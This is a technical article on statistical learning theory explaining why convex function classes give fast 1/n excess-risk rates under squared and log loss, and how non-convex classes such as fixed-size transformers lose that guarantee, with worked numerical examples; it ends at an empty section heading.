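# Convexity and fast generalisation rates: why transformer classes lose the guarantee and what replaces it

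## Excess risk, learning rates and the three meanings of convexity

Statistical learning theory studies how well a prediction rule that fits a sample of data will do on new data from the same source. Many of its results are learning rates, which bound how fast the rule's shortfall shrinks as the sample grows. Under squared error, the rate depends on the shape of the set of rules the learner chooses from. If the set is small and convex, meaning that the average of any two rules in the set is also in the set, a fast rate is guaranteed for any data source. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, form a non-convex set when their size is fixed, so the guarantee does not cover them.

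### The learning problem

The data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), drawn independently from a distribution P. A predictor f turns an input x into a guess f(x), and a loss measures the error in that guess. The squared loss, for example, is (f(x) − y)². The risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new pair from P. The learner does not know P, so it uses the training loss Rₙ(f), the average loss over the sample.

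Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses, from a function class F, the function f̂ with the lowest training loss. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes supervised deep learning, in statistical terms, as ERM over a set of neural networks.

We can compare f̂ with two natural benchmarks. The best in class, f*, is a function in F with the lowest risk. The Bayes predictor has the lowest risk among all functions, and for squared loss it is the average of y given x. F is well-specified if it contains the Bayes predictor and misspecified otherwise. Suppose x is uniform on [−1, 1], y equals x² exactly, and F is the set of straight lines. The Bayes predictor is x², with zero risk. The best line is the constant 1/3, with risk 4/45, or about 0.089.

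Excess risk is R(f̂) − R(f*). A learner that returns a line with risk 0.100 therefore has excess risk of about 0.011, because f* itself has risk 0.089. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, instead measure excess risk from the Bayes predictor and then split it into approximation error (the 0.089) and estimation error (the 0.011). *Toward fast rates*, a tutorial review by Ohn and Kim, also starts from the Bayes predictor. Excess risk measured this way can be compared with a bound relative to f* only after accounting for the approximation error.

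A learner is proper if it must output a member of F, as ERM does, and improper if it may output something else, such as the average of two members of F when F is not convex. The benchmark can be f* in both cases.

### Where the slow rate comes from

The textbook analysis of ERM splits the excess risk into three differences:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂)] + [Rₙ(f̂) − Rₙ(f*)] + [Rₙ(f*) − R(f*)]

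The difference Rₙ(f̂) − Rₙ(f*) cannot be positive, because f̂ has the lowest training loss in F. The excess risk is therefore at most the sum of two gaps between training loss and risk, one for f* and one for f̂.

The gap is easy to control for f*. Because f* does not depend on the sample, Rₙ(f*) is an average of n independent terms with mean R(f*). If each term has standard deviation σ, the average has standard deviation σ/√n. This is already the slow rate, even before accounting for the search over the function class.

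The function f̂ is harder, because the learner picked it for its low training loss and some of that lowness may be luck. The usual remedy is to bound the gap for every function in F at once. Take N functions whose losses lie in an interval of length C. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that any given function has a gap above ε to 2·exp(−2nε²/C²). Adding up over the class limits the chance that some function has such a gap to N times as much. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound in Petersen and Zech: with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap in the class is at most

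C·√((log N + log(2/δ)) / (2n)).

The excess risk of ERM is then at most twice this bound. With C = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound on the gap is 0.014 for a single function, 0.023 for a thousand functions and 0.030 for a million. The bound grows slowly with the number of functions N because it depends on N only through its logarithm. The square root in the order √(log N / n) comes from the fluctuation of a single average.

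For infinite classes, Petersen and Zech replace N with a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F to a given accuracy. This gives a bound of the same 1/√n form for neural networks with bounded weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that such uniform bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

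Bartlett and colleagues point out that a bound on the largest gap between training loss and risk over F cannot shrink faster than 1/√n once F contains a function whose loss varies at all, but the excess risk of ERM can. In the simplest example, F contains every constant prediction, and y has mean μ and variance σ². ERM returns the sample mean, so its excess risk is (sample mean − μ)², which has expected value σ²/n. With σ² = 1 and n = 10,000, the expected excess risk is 0.0001. If y is normally distributed, the training loss of the fixed constant μ typically differs from its risk by about 0.014, more than a hundred times as much.

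The discrepancy arises because ERM only compares the training losses of different functions. A sample with unusually noisy labels raises the training loss of every constant near μ by almost the same amount, and the shared increase cancels. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses this to explain why raw risk usually deviates at a rate of 1/√n even under squared loss, while regret (its term for excess risk) has a much smaller variance.

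Cancellation is not enough by itself, though. Ohn and Kim run the global argument on differences in loss from the best predictor, for a finite class that contains it, and still get √(2B² log N / n), where B bounds the size of the differences. Their calculation allows for the noisiest difference anywhere in F. A better bound has to use the fact that f̂ tends to land near f*, where the differences are small. For squared loss this is visible in the algebra:

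(f − y)² − (f* − y)² = (f − f*)(f + f* − 2y)

The right-hand side shrinks with the distance between f and f*. If the class is convex, a function with small excess risk must also be close to f*, which does not follow from the algebra alone. This is how small convex classes reach a rate of 1/n.

### What the rates cost

Excess risk falls as 1/√n at the slow rate and as 1/n at the fast rate, up to logarithmic factors. Cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as much data at the slow rate and 10 times as much at the fast rate. With all constants set to one, reaching an excess risk of 0.001 takes a million examples at the slow rate and a thousand at the fast rate. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) covers these rates and those in between with the general form (complexity/n)^α, where α is between 1/2 and 1.

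The exponent of n alone does not determine which bound is smaller. Suppose one theorem gives a bound of d/n, where d is the number of parameters, and another gives 1/√n with no dependence on d. The d/n bound is smaller only when n exceeds d², which is 10¹⁸ examples for a model with a billion parameters.

### Three properties called convexity

A loss, a training objective and a function class can each be convex. The three are easy to confuse because proofs about ERM often use more than one of them.

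The squared loss is convex in the guess, which means that for a fixed y, the loss of the average of two guesses is never more than the average of their losses. If y = 1, the guesses 0 and 2 each have a loss of 1, and their average has a loss of 0. This holds whether the guesses come from a straight line or a transformer, so convexity of the loss cannot explain why transformers lack a guarantee that straight lines have.

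Convexity of the training objective is about the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that determine a function f_θ. The objective is convex if Rₙ(f_θ), plotted against θ, has the shape of a bowl. Every local minimum is then a global one, and standard methods find it. Bartlett and colleagues describe the classical tractable cases as those with a convex loss and parameters that enter linearly; for neural networks, several natural versions of ERM are NP-hard, so no efficient worst-case algorithm is known. This kind of convexity concerns optimisation. If training stops at a function whose training loss is η above the minimum, the decomposition above gains an extra η and is otherwise unchanged.

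A function class F is convex if, for any f and g in F and any λ between 0 and 1, the function λf + (1 − λ)g is also in F. The outputs of this function are weighted averages of the outputs of f and g. Averaging the parameters of two networks always gives another network of the same architecture, but its outputs are generally not the average of theirs, so being able to average parameters does not make the class convex.

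The convexity of the class governs the rates. For a fixed class F, the excess risk of ERM depends on which functions F contains, not on how they are parametrised. Van Erven and colleagues count this independence among the outstanding features of the early bounds by Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

A calculation by Petersen and Zech connects the three meanings. Because the loss is convex in the prediction, the training loss is convex as a function of the predictor, so the average of f and g has training loss no higher than the average of their training losses. The non-convexity in neural network training therefore comes from the parametrisation. One cannot simply train in the space of functions instead, because sets of networks with a fixed architecture are typically not convex, and the straight path from f to g may leave F.

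Some of these properties can hold while others fail, even in a model with two parameters. Let f(x) = abx, where a and b are any real numbers. For a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the training loss is (ab − 1)². The loss is 0 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is not convex in the parameters. The origin is a saddle point, from which the loss falls along a = b and rises along a = −b. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent that starts exactly at the origin stays there.

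Viewed as a set of functions, the same model consists of the lines through the origin, f(x) = cx with c = ab. The average of two such lines is another, so the class is convex. ERM over it is ordinary least squares with one slope. If c* is the best slope and ĉ is the fitted one, the excess risk is E[x²]·(ĉ − c*)², which depends on a and b only through their product. The class is still convex when both parameters are limited to [−1, 1], because c then ranges over [−1, 1].

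The training loss can also be convex in the parameters when the class is not convex. One example is f(x) = θˣ, where x is either 1 or 2, so that each θ gives the pair of predictions (θ, θ²). These pairs form a parabola, and the class is not convex because the average of the pairs for θ = 1 and θ = −1 is (0, 1), which is not on the parabola. Yet on a sample where both inputs appear equally often, the squared loss is convex in θ whenever the labels at x = 2 average 1/2 or less. Convex training loss on one data set therefore does not show that the class is convex. If squared loss is convex in θ for every data set, with labels of any size, then the predictions must be linear in θ up to a constant, and the class is convex if the set of parameters is convex.

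### Uniform and fixed-distribution rates

A rate also needs a statement of which distributions it covers. A uniform rate bounds the excess risk for every distribution P with the same constant. A fixed-distribution rate describes the learning curve for one P as n grows, with a constant that may depend on P. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that under a uniform rate the worst distribution may change with the sample size. The uniform bound then follows the upper envelope of many learning curves, each of which may fall much faster than the envelope.

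Two classifiers are enough to show this. Suppose their error rates differ by g, and ERM chooses between them using n examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of choosing the worse one is at most exp(−ng²/2). That choice raises the error rate by g, so the expected excess risk is at most g·exp(−ng²/2). For a fixed gap of 0.1, this bound falls exponentially with n, from 0.061 at n = 100 to 0.0007 at n = 1,000. If the gap can depend on n, the bound is largest at g = 1/√n, where it is about 0.61/√n. The sampling noise in the comparison is then as large as the gap, so ERM can pick the worse classifier with a probability that does not vanish as n grows. The worst gap is about 0.03 at n = 1,000 and about 0.003 at n = 100,000, so no single distribution is the worst at both sample sizes.

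*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) works this out for binary classification in general, without assuming that any classifier in the class is perfect. The best uniform rate for learnable classes is 1/√n. For each fixed distribution, every finite class with at least two members allows an exponential rate. Infinite classes fall into three groups: those where the excess error falls nearly exponentially, those where it falls strictly faster than 1/√n, and those where no rate holds for every distribution. These theorems concern right-or-wrong loss and do not carry over to squared loss as they stand. The two-classifier calculation does carry over, because it needs only bounded losses.

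A proof that a class lacks a uniform fast rate therefore does not show that learning is slow on any particular data set. Van Erven and colleagues make the same distinction for non-convex classes, where ERM has no uniform fast bound but distribution-dependent bounds remain possible. Bousquet and colleagues argue that the fixed-distribution curve is the one practitioners measure, since they train on growing samples from one source. However, the uniform bound has the practical advantage that its constant is known before any data arrive. In the two-classifier case, a learner must already know g to calculate from the exponential rate how many examples to collect.

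## What a convex class guarantees

The fast rate for small convex classes depends on one inequality. The squared distance between f and f* is the average squared difference between their predictions, E(f − f*)². In a convex class under squared loss, it is at most the excess risk R(f) − R(f*), whatever the distribution of the data.

### The derivative of the risk at f*

Take any other function f in a convex class F. For t between 0 and 1, the function f_t = f* + t(f − f*) is a weighted average of f* and f, so it is also in F. Its risk is quadratic in t:

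R(f_t) = R(f*) + 2t·E[(f* − y)(f − f*)] + t²·E(f − f*)²

No function in F has lower risk than f*, so R(f_t) is at least R(f*) for every t. When t is very small, the t² term is negligible next to the linear one, so the linear coefficient 2E[(f* − y)(f − f*)] cannot be negative. This coefficient is the derivative of the risk at f* in the direction of f. Setting t = 1 and dropping it gives

E(f − f*)² ≤ R(f) − R(f*).

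The argument uses convexity only once, to keep f_t inside F for small t. If the path from f* to f left the class, the risk could fall along the first part of the path without contradicting the choice of f*.

Suppose F contains the constants between 0 and 1, and y has mean 1.5. The best constant, f*, is then 1. The constant 0.8 has excess risk 0.7² − 0.5² = 0.24, while its squared distance from f* is 0.04. If y has mean 0.5 instead, f* is 0.5, and the excess risk of 0.8 is 0.09, which equals its squared distance from f*. The derivative of the risk at f* is zero here because the class contains constants on both sides of f*.

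*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) gives the geometric version. The best in class, f*, is the projection of the Bayes predictor onto F, which is the point of F closest to it. If F is convex, the angle at f* between the Bayes predictor and any other member of F is at least 90 degrees. If F is a linear space, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes Pythagoras' theorem. The same derivative argument works for any loss whose risk curves upwards at f* by at least κ times the squared distance, and gives κ·E(f − f*)² ≤ R(f) − R(f*).

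Two functions that both minimise the risk over a convex class are therefore at distance zero from each other, so the class has only one best function, up to differences on inputs that never occur.

A well-specified class needs no convexity for any of this. If f* is the Bayes predictor, its errors average to zero at every x, the linear coefficient vanishes, and excess risk equals squared distance in any class. Convexity matters when the class is misspecified. Without it, comparing both f and f* with the Bayes predictor gives only

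E(f − f*)² ≤ 2(R(f) − R(f*)) + 4A,

where A is the approximation error, the excess of R(f*) over the Bayes risk. More data does not shrink A, so this bound allows a function with almost no excess risk to be far from f*. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026) has the same remainder in its comparison of risk and distance for a non-convex class.

### From distance to variance

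Recall that the excess loss of f on one example, its loss minus that of f*, equals (f − f*)(f + f* − 2y). Suppose every prediction and every label lies between −M and M. The second factor is then at most 4M in size, so

E[(excess loss)²] ≤ 16M²·E(f − f*)² ≤ 16M²·(R(f) − R(f*)).

For every f in F, the second moment of the excess loss is at most 16M² times its mean. This is the Bernstein condition. When M = 1, the constant is 16, the value in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*.

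The Bernstein condition limits how much a bad function can benefit from chance in the training sample. ERM can return f only if f's training loss is no higher than that of f*, so the sample average of the excess loss must be zero or less, although its mean is the excess risk r. Under the condition, the standard deviation of that average is at most 4M√(r/n). With M = 1, n = 10,000 and r = 0.04, this bound is 0.008, so ERM can return f only if the average falls at least five standard deviations below its mean. If we know only that the excess loss lies between −4 and 4, the standard deviation could be 0.04, and a fall of one standard deviation would be enough.

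In general, r overtakes its own noise once it exceeds 16M²/n. Without the Bernstein condition, it has to exceed 4M²/√n.

That calculation is for a single function chosen in advance, and ERM searches over many. Bernstein's inequality, which refines Hoeffding's by taking the variance into account, bounds the chance that a given function with excess risk r beats f* by exp(−nr/(38M²)). Adding up over N functions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none with excess risk above

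38M²·(log N + log(1/δ))/n

has a training loss as low as that of f*. The square root in the slow-rate bound has gone.

A convex class with more than one member is infinite, so N has to be a covering number. Let F consist of functions w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x), where the features φ are fixed, the weights w form a convex set and predictions stay within M. A set of (1 + 2M/a)^d members of F approximates every other member to within a. Choosing a = 1/n makes log N about d·log(2Mn) and adds an error of order 1/n. The bound on the excess risk of ERM is then of order d·log n/n.

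The gain is small at low sample sizes because the constants are large. With d = 10, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the fast bound is 0.39 and the slow bound from the previous section is 0.57. At n = 1,000,000, they are 0.0056 and 0.069.

### The fixed-point equation

The factor log n is an artefact of covering the whole class at one fine scale. Local Rademacher complexity removes it by measuring only the part of the class near f*. Draw a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1, for each example, and define

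A(r) = E max (1/n) Σ sᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)),

where the maximum is over functions in F with E(f − f*)² ≤ r. A(r) is large if functions near f* can match random signs well, which is a way of measuring how well they can fit noise.

For the d-dimensional class, A(r) is at most √(dr/n). We can choose the features to be uncorrelated, each with mean square 1. Then f − f* is a combination of these features, with squared coefficients that sum to at most r. The best match to the signs is at most √r times the length of a vector of d averages, each with variance 1/n.

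Now let r be the excess risk of ERM. The argument has four steps.

1. By the derivative inequality, E(f̂ − f*)² is at most r, so f̂ is among the functions that A(r) covers.
2. The average excess loss of f̂ on the sample is at most zero and its true mean is r. So r is at most the largest gap between mean and sample average among those functions.
3. The expected size of that gap is at most 8M·A(r). A factor of 2 comes from replacing the true mean with a second sample, and 4M is the steepest slope of the squared loss on the allowed range.
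4. Therefore r ≤ 8M√(dr/n). Dividing by √r and squaring gives r ≤ 64M²d/n.

In step 4, r appears on both sides of the inequality, and the largest r that satisfies it is the fixed point of the right-hand side. Repeated substitution shows how the rate improves. Without the constants, and with d = 10, n = 10,000 and a starting value of r = 1 (the whole class), the map r → √(dr/n) gives 0.032, then 0.0056, 0.0024 and 0.0015, approaching d/n = 0.001. The first value, √(d/n), is the slow rate, where a global analysis stops. A local analysis continues by substituting each result back in as a smaller radius.

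These four steps assume that r is known in advance and ignore the variation of the gap around its expected size. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2004) fix both problems in *Local Rademacher Complexities*. They split the class into shells by distance from f*, rescale each shell, and apply a concentration inequality that accounts for the variance. When |f(x) − y| never exceeds 1, their theorem bounds the excess risk of a d-dimensional class by 705d/n + 49·log(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the first term is 0.705. No loss exceeds 1 in this problem, so the bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee at that sample size, although it does establish the rate. Bartlett and colleagues attribute the 705 to their method of proof and say that a different method would have given 7.

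The fixed point can be small even for a class with infinitely many features. Bartlett and colleagues treat kernel classes, which can be of this kind. If λᵢ is the variance in the i-th direction, the local complexity is at most √((2/n)·Σ min(r, λᵢ)). A direction with λᵢ below r contributes only λᵢ to the sum, so as r shrinks, the bound depends mainly on how many directions have variance above r. If the λᵢ fall exponentially, the bound on the excess risk is of order log n/n.

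The paper uses convexity a second time, to estimate the local complexity from the data. Because f* is unknown, the estimate centres the ball at f̂ instead, and the proof then needs every segment from f̂ to another member to stay in the class. This second use of convexity is easier to avoid when the centre is fixed, because adding the missing segments increases the class's covering numbers only moderately. However, adding them does not restore the derivative inequality for the original class.

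*Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2007) shows that, for a fixed distribution, the excess risk of ERM falls faster than 1/√n if near-best functions are close together and the class is not too large. The further improvement to 1/n in small classes comes from the proportionality between variance and excess risk.

### Checking the rate against least squares

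Ordinary least squares is ERM over all linear combinations of d features. Suppose the true function is linear, the inputs are fixed, and the noise has variance σ². The error in the fitted values is then the projection of the noise onto a d-dimensional space. Each of the d directions contributes σ²/n to the average squared error, so the expected excess risk on those inputs is σ²d/n. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) gives this as the standard bound for fixed inputs. With a single constant feature, the estimate is the sample mean, and its expected excess risk is σ²/n.

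When the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution and the risk is measured on new inputs, the excess risk is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1). For d = 10, n = 10,000 and σ² = 1, this is 0.001001, compared with 0.001000 for σ²d/n. *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* (2020) notes that the excess risk in the normal case does not depend on the correlations between the inputs or the size of the true weights.

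The local argument therefore has the right dependence on d and n, but its constant is 64M² where least squares has the noise variance σ². When the labels are nearly noiseless, σ² can be much smaller than 64M².

### The sample complexity bound

Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, had already proved a fast rate for convex classes in terms of sample complexity, the number of examples that guarantees an excess risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For a convex class of finite pseudodimension, it is at most of order

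(1/ε)·(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

The pseudodimension of F is the largest number of inputs at which members of F can fall above or below some set of thresholds, one per input, in every combination. For the class of all linear combinations of d features, it is d. The bound is agnostic, meaning that it holds even if F does not contain the Bayes predictor.

With the hidden constants set to one and δ = 0.05, reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 760 examples and reaching ε = 0.001 takes about 9,900. Making ε ten times smaller requires about thirteen times the data, rather than ten, because of the ln(1/ε) term. For a non-convex class, Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ln(1/δ)/ε² on the number of examples a proper learner needs, which corresponds to the slow rate.

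### Log loss and convex sets of densities

Language models train on log loss, not squared loss. Let the class be a set of probability densities, and let the loss of a density p on a data point z be −log p(z). ERM is then maximum likelihood. Let p* be the density in the set with the lowest expected log loss. If the set is convex, it contains (1 − t)p* + tp for every other member p, and the derivative of the expected loss along this path at t = 0 is

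−E[(p − p*)/p*] = 1 − E[p/p*].

The derivative cannot be negative, so E[p/p*] ≤ 1. The expectation is over the true distribution, which need not be in the set. Van Erven and colleagues credit this inequality for misspecified convex sets to Li's 1999 doctoral thesis. If the set contains the true density, then p* is that density, the inequality holds for any p, and convexity is again unnecessary.

Suppose a coin is fair and the set contains all heads probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9. This set is convex, and its best member is 0.6. For the member 0.9, the average ratio of its probability for the outcome to the best member's is ½·(0.9/0.6) + ½·(0.1/0.4) = 0.875. A set containing only 0.2 and 0.8 is not convex. Its two members are equally good, and the average ratio of one to the other is ½·4 + ½·¼ = 2.125.

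The inequality limits how often a worse density can look better than p*. Over n independent examples, the likelihood of p divided by that of p* also has an expected value of at most 1. The chance that p's likelihood is at least 100 times that of p* is therefore at most 1%.

Taking square roots turns this into a fast rate. Let h = 1 − E√(p/p*), which is zero only if p and p* agree on the data and grows as they move apart. The probability that p has a likelihood at least as high as that of p* is at most (1 − h)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nh). With probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood over N members of the set therefore selects a density with h no larger than log(N/δ)/n. This fast rate is for h. Van Erven and colleagues point out that a fast rate for the excess log loss itself requires further assumptions, because a density that gives an observed outcome a probability near zero has a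 very large loss.

The set may also lack a best member. *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (2023) quotes a form of Li's theorem that covers this case, provided some member has finite divergence from the truth. All sequences of members whose expected loss approaches the infimum converge to the same limit, and the inequality holds with that limit in place of p*.

Convexity now refers to averages of densities. *Universal Inference* (2019) lists several convex sets, including all mixtures of given base distributions, monotone densities with the same support, and distributions with the same median. The normal densities with variance 1 do not form a convex set, because the average of two with different means is not normal.

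For yes-or-no outcomes, a class can instead be convex in the log-odds, as in logistic regression. Log loss is convex in the log-odds, so van der Laan's general version of the derivative argument applies, with κ equal to half the smallest value of p(1 − p). If the log-odds range from −5 to 5, κ is about 0.0033, and a function's squared distance from f*, measured in log-odds, can be up to 300 times its excess risk. Li's inequality has no such constant, but it requires the probabilities themselves to form a convex set.

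### Very rich convex classes

The derivative inequality holds in a convex class of any size, but the rate also depends on the fixed point, which grows with the richness of the class. Richness is usually measured by how fast the logarithm of the covering number grows as the accuracy a gets finer. This logarithm grows as d·log(1/a) for a class with d parameters and as a power, (1/a)^α, for richer classes.

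For a bounded convex class that contains the true function, ERM has a worst-case excess risk of order n^(−2/(2+α)) when α is below 2, and no other estimator has a better rate (Kur and Rakhlin, 2021, *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*). The rate is close to n^(−1) when α is very small and slows towards n^(−1/2) as α approaches 2. For functions of one variable with two bounded derivatives, α is 1/2 and the rate is n^(−4/5).

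Above α = 2, ERM can be worse than other estimators even when the class is convex. The best possible rate may still be n^(−2/(2+α)), but the worst-case rate of ERM can be as slow as n^(−1/α). Kur and Rakhlin's example is the class of convex functions on a d-dimensional cube with slopes of at most 1. The class is itself convex, because an average of convex functions is convex. The best rate is n^(−4/(d+4)), and ERM is slower when d ≥ 5. In eight dimensions, the best rate is n^(−1/3), but ERM achieves only n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With constants set to one, reaching an excess risk of 0.1 takes 1,000 examples at the best rate and 10,000 at ERM's rate.

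These are worst-case rates over the true function. In the same eight-dimensional class, ERM has a rate of about n^(−1/2) when the true function is made of a few flat pieces. *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2023) proves, under its assumptions, that ERM over a convex class matches the best worst-case rate for at least one true function in the class. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) shows that least squares has the optimal rate even over some rich classes with α above 2, such as functions of three or more variables that increase in each of them.

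A model that depends smoothly on a fixed number of bounded parameters counts as small in this sense, because its log covering number grows only as log(1/a).

### Unbounded data and the noise level

The guarantee covers only distributions that keep predictions and labels within M. Linear functions with unrestricted weights break this condition. *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* notes that, with no assumption on the distribution, any algorithm that returns a linear predictor can have arbitrarily large excess risk. Restricting the weights to a ball does not fully solve the problem, because least squares over the ball can still be suboptimal when the data are only assumed to be bounded.

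*Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) criticises the bounded theory on two grounds. The theory excludes normally distributed noise, the most basic model in statistics, because a normal variable has no upper limit, and its bounds do not account for the noise level. In one example, the class consists of linear functions whose weights have absolute values summing to at most R, the inputs are random signs, and the noise has size σ. For large samples, the bounded theory gives a squared distance of order R²d/n between f̂ and f*, but the correct order is σ²d/n. If R = 1 and σ = 0.01, the first is 10,000 times the second.

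Mendelson starts by splitting the excess loss into two parts:

(f − f*)² + 2(f* − y)(f − f*)

ERM cannot choose f if the sample average of this sum is positive. The squared part therefore only has to be large enough, and a few very large values do no harm. Standard concentration arguments also require an upper bound on the squared part, which can fail. Suppose a variable equals 200 with probability 10⁻⁸ and 1 otherwise, so that its mean square is 1.0004. In a sample of 10,000, a single value of 200 adds about 4 to the average square, which violates an upper bound close to the mean but makes a lower bound easier to satisfy.

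For the lower bound, Mendelson assumes a small-ball condition, which requires positive constants u and q such that the difference between any two functions in the class is at least u times its root-mean-square size with probability at least q. The difference is then at least that large on about qn of the n examples, so its average square over the sample is at least of order qu² times its expected square, except with exponentially small probability. The condition holds, for example, when the fourth moment of every difference is at most a constant times the square of its second moment.

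The noise enters through the other part, 2(f* − y)(f − f*). Its mean is the derivative from the start of the argument, which cannot be negative in a convex class. Only random fluctuations in this part can therefore make f fit the sample better than f*, and they shrink as the noise decreases. Mendelson's theorem bounds the distance from f̂ to f* by twice the larger of two quantities. One reflects how far apart functions can be while agreeing on the sample, and the other reflects how strongly the class can correlate with the noise. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* (2025) uses the same split to analyse learning in the closed convex hull of a class, the smallest closed convex class that contains it.

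Mendelson's theorem bounds the distance to f*, but excess risk can be larger. In the class of constants between 0 and 1 with y averaging 1.5, the constant 0.9 is at squared distance 0.01 from f* = 1 but has excess risk 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11. A bound on distance gives the same rate for excess risk when the derivative of the risk at f* is zero, as in a linear space or a well-specified class. Otherwise the linear term in the excess risk needs its own bound.

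## How a non-convex class brings back the slow rate

The derivative argument fails when the path from f* to another function leaves the class. The smallest class where this happens has two members.

### Two constants

Let F contain only the constants −1 and +1, and let y be +1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise, which gives it mean 0.01. A wrong guess has squared loss 4 and a right one 0. The risk of +1 is therefore 4 × 0.495 = 1.98 and the risk of −1 is 2.02, so −1 has an excess risk of 0.04.

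ERM returns the constant that matches most of the labels. At n = 10,000, the sample mean has expected value 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, so it falls below zero with probability about 0.16. The expected excess risk is 0.16 × 0.04, or about 0.006.

Now let F be the whole interval [−1, 1]. The best constant is 0.01, and the expected excess risk of ERM relative to it is the variance of the sample mean, 0.0001. The interval contains both of the original constants, yet ERM's expected excess risk is about sixty times smaller.

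With 100 times as much data and a mean of 0.001, the standard deviation of the sample mean is also 0.001, so ERM still picks the wrong constant with probability 0.16. The wrong constant has an excess risk of 0.004, so the expected excess risk is about 0.0006. For ERM over the interval, it is 0.000001. The expected excess risk has fallen tenfold for the two constants and a hundredfold for the interval.

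For any small mean μ > 0, the expected excess risk over the two constants is about 4μ·Φ(−μ√n), where Φ(−t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −t. The table lists this excess risk for three fixed means and for the worst mean at each sample size.

| n | Mean 0.1 | Mean 0.01 | Mean 0.001 | Worst mean for this n | Interval [−1, 1], worst mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.0020 | 0.068 | 0.01 |
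| 10,000 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0063 | 0.0018 | 0.0068 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00063 | 0.00068 | 0.000001 |

As with the two classifiers earlier, the slow rate, here 0.68/√n, appears only when the mean can change with n. The worst mean is about 0.75/√n. When the mean is exactly zero, the two constants are equally good, so ERM loses nothing by picking either.

The Bernstein condition requires the second moment of the excess loss to be at most a constant times its mean. The excess loss of −1 on one example is (−1 − y)² − (1 − y)² = 4y, which has second moment 16 and mean 4μ, so the ratio is 4/μ. That is 400 for μ = 0.01 and 4,000 for μ = 0.001. The ratio grows without limit as μ approaches zero, so no single constant works for every μ. In the interval, the ratio never exceeds 16.

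The derivative inequality fails for the same reason. The squared distance between the two constants is 4, a hundred times the excess risk of 0.04. As the prediction moves from +1 to −1, the risk falls from 1.98 to about 1.00 near zero, then rises to 2.02. If the class were the whole interval, the constant at that minimum would be the best in class. Here the class contains only the two endpoints, so the learner must choose between two distant functions with nearly equal risks.

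No other rule for choosing between the two constants avoids the slow rate. Suppose the mean is either 0.01 or −0.01. The sample is more likely under the mean whose sign matches the majority label, so following the majority minimises the sum of the two error probabilities. With n = 10,000, any rule, randomised or not, therefore has an error probability of at least 0.16 for one of the two means, and an expected excess risk of at least 0.006.

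### Targets with two best approximations

In the example, the Bayes predictor, which we call the target, is the constant 0.01. This is close to 0, which is equally far from −1 and +1. In general, a target has a tie if two different functions in F are equally close to it and no function in F is closer. A convex class has no ties because the closest function to any target is unique.

Even a class that forms a single smooth curve with one parameter can have a tie and the slow rate. One example is the earlier parabola of predictions (θ, θ²), from the functions f(x) = θˣ on the inputs 1 and 2, with θ between −1 and 1. The target (0, 1) has two best approximations, (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5). Suppose the inputs are equally likely, y is always 1 at x = 2, and y is ±1 with mean 0.01 at x = 1. The best θ is then positive, but the ERM estimate has the same sign as the average label at x = 1. With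 n = 10,000, about 5,000 examples contribute to that average, and it is negative with probability 0.24. A wrong sign adds 0.014 to the risk, which contributes about 0.0034 to the expected excess risk. With a mean of 0.001 and a million examples, the contribution is about 0.00034, which is only 10 times smaller for a sample 100 times larger, as the slow rate predicts.

A tie slows ERM only if the target can lie near it. If the labels in the two-constants problem always lie between 0.5 and 1, the target is at least 0.5 away from the tie at zero. The Bernstein ratio is then 4E[y²]/E[y], which is at most 4, so ERM attains the fast rate even though the class is not convex.

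To see how the risk behaves near a tie, let T be a target with a tie, let f* be one of its best approximations, and move the target a fraction λ of the way towards f*:

T_λ = (1 − λ)T + λf*

Expanding the squares gives, for any function f,

E(f − T_λ)² − E(f* − T_λ)² = (1 − λ)·[E(f − T)² − E(f* − T)²] + λ·E(f − f*)².

The left-hand side is the excess risk of f when the target is T_λ. The bracket cannot be negative for f in F, because no function in F is closer to T than f*. The excess risk is therefore at least λ times the squared distance between f and f*, so f* is now the single best function in F. For a function f₁ that tied with f* when the target was T, the bracket is zero and the excess risk is exactly λ·E(f₁ − f*)². In the two-constants problem with λ = 0.01, this is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04.

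### Mendelson's lower bound for ERM

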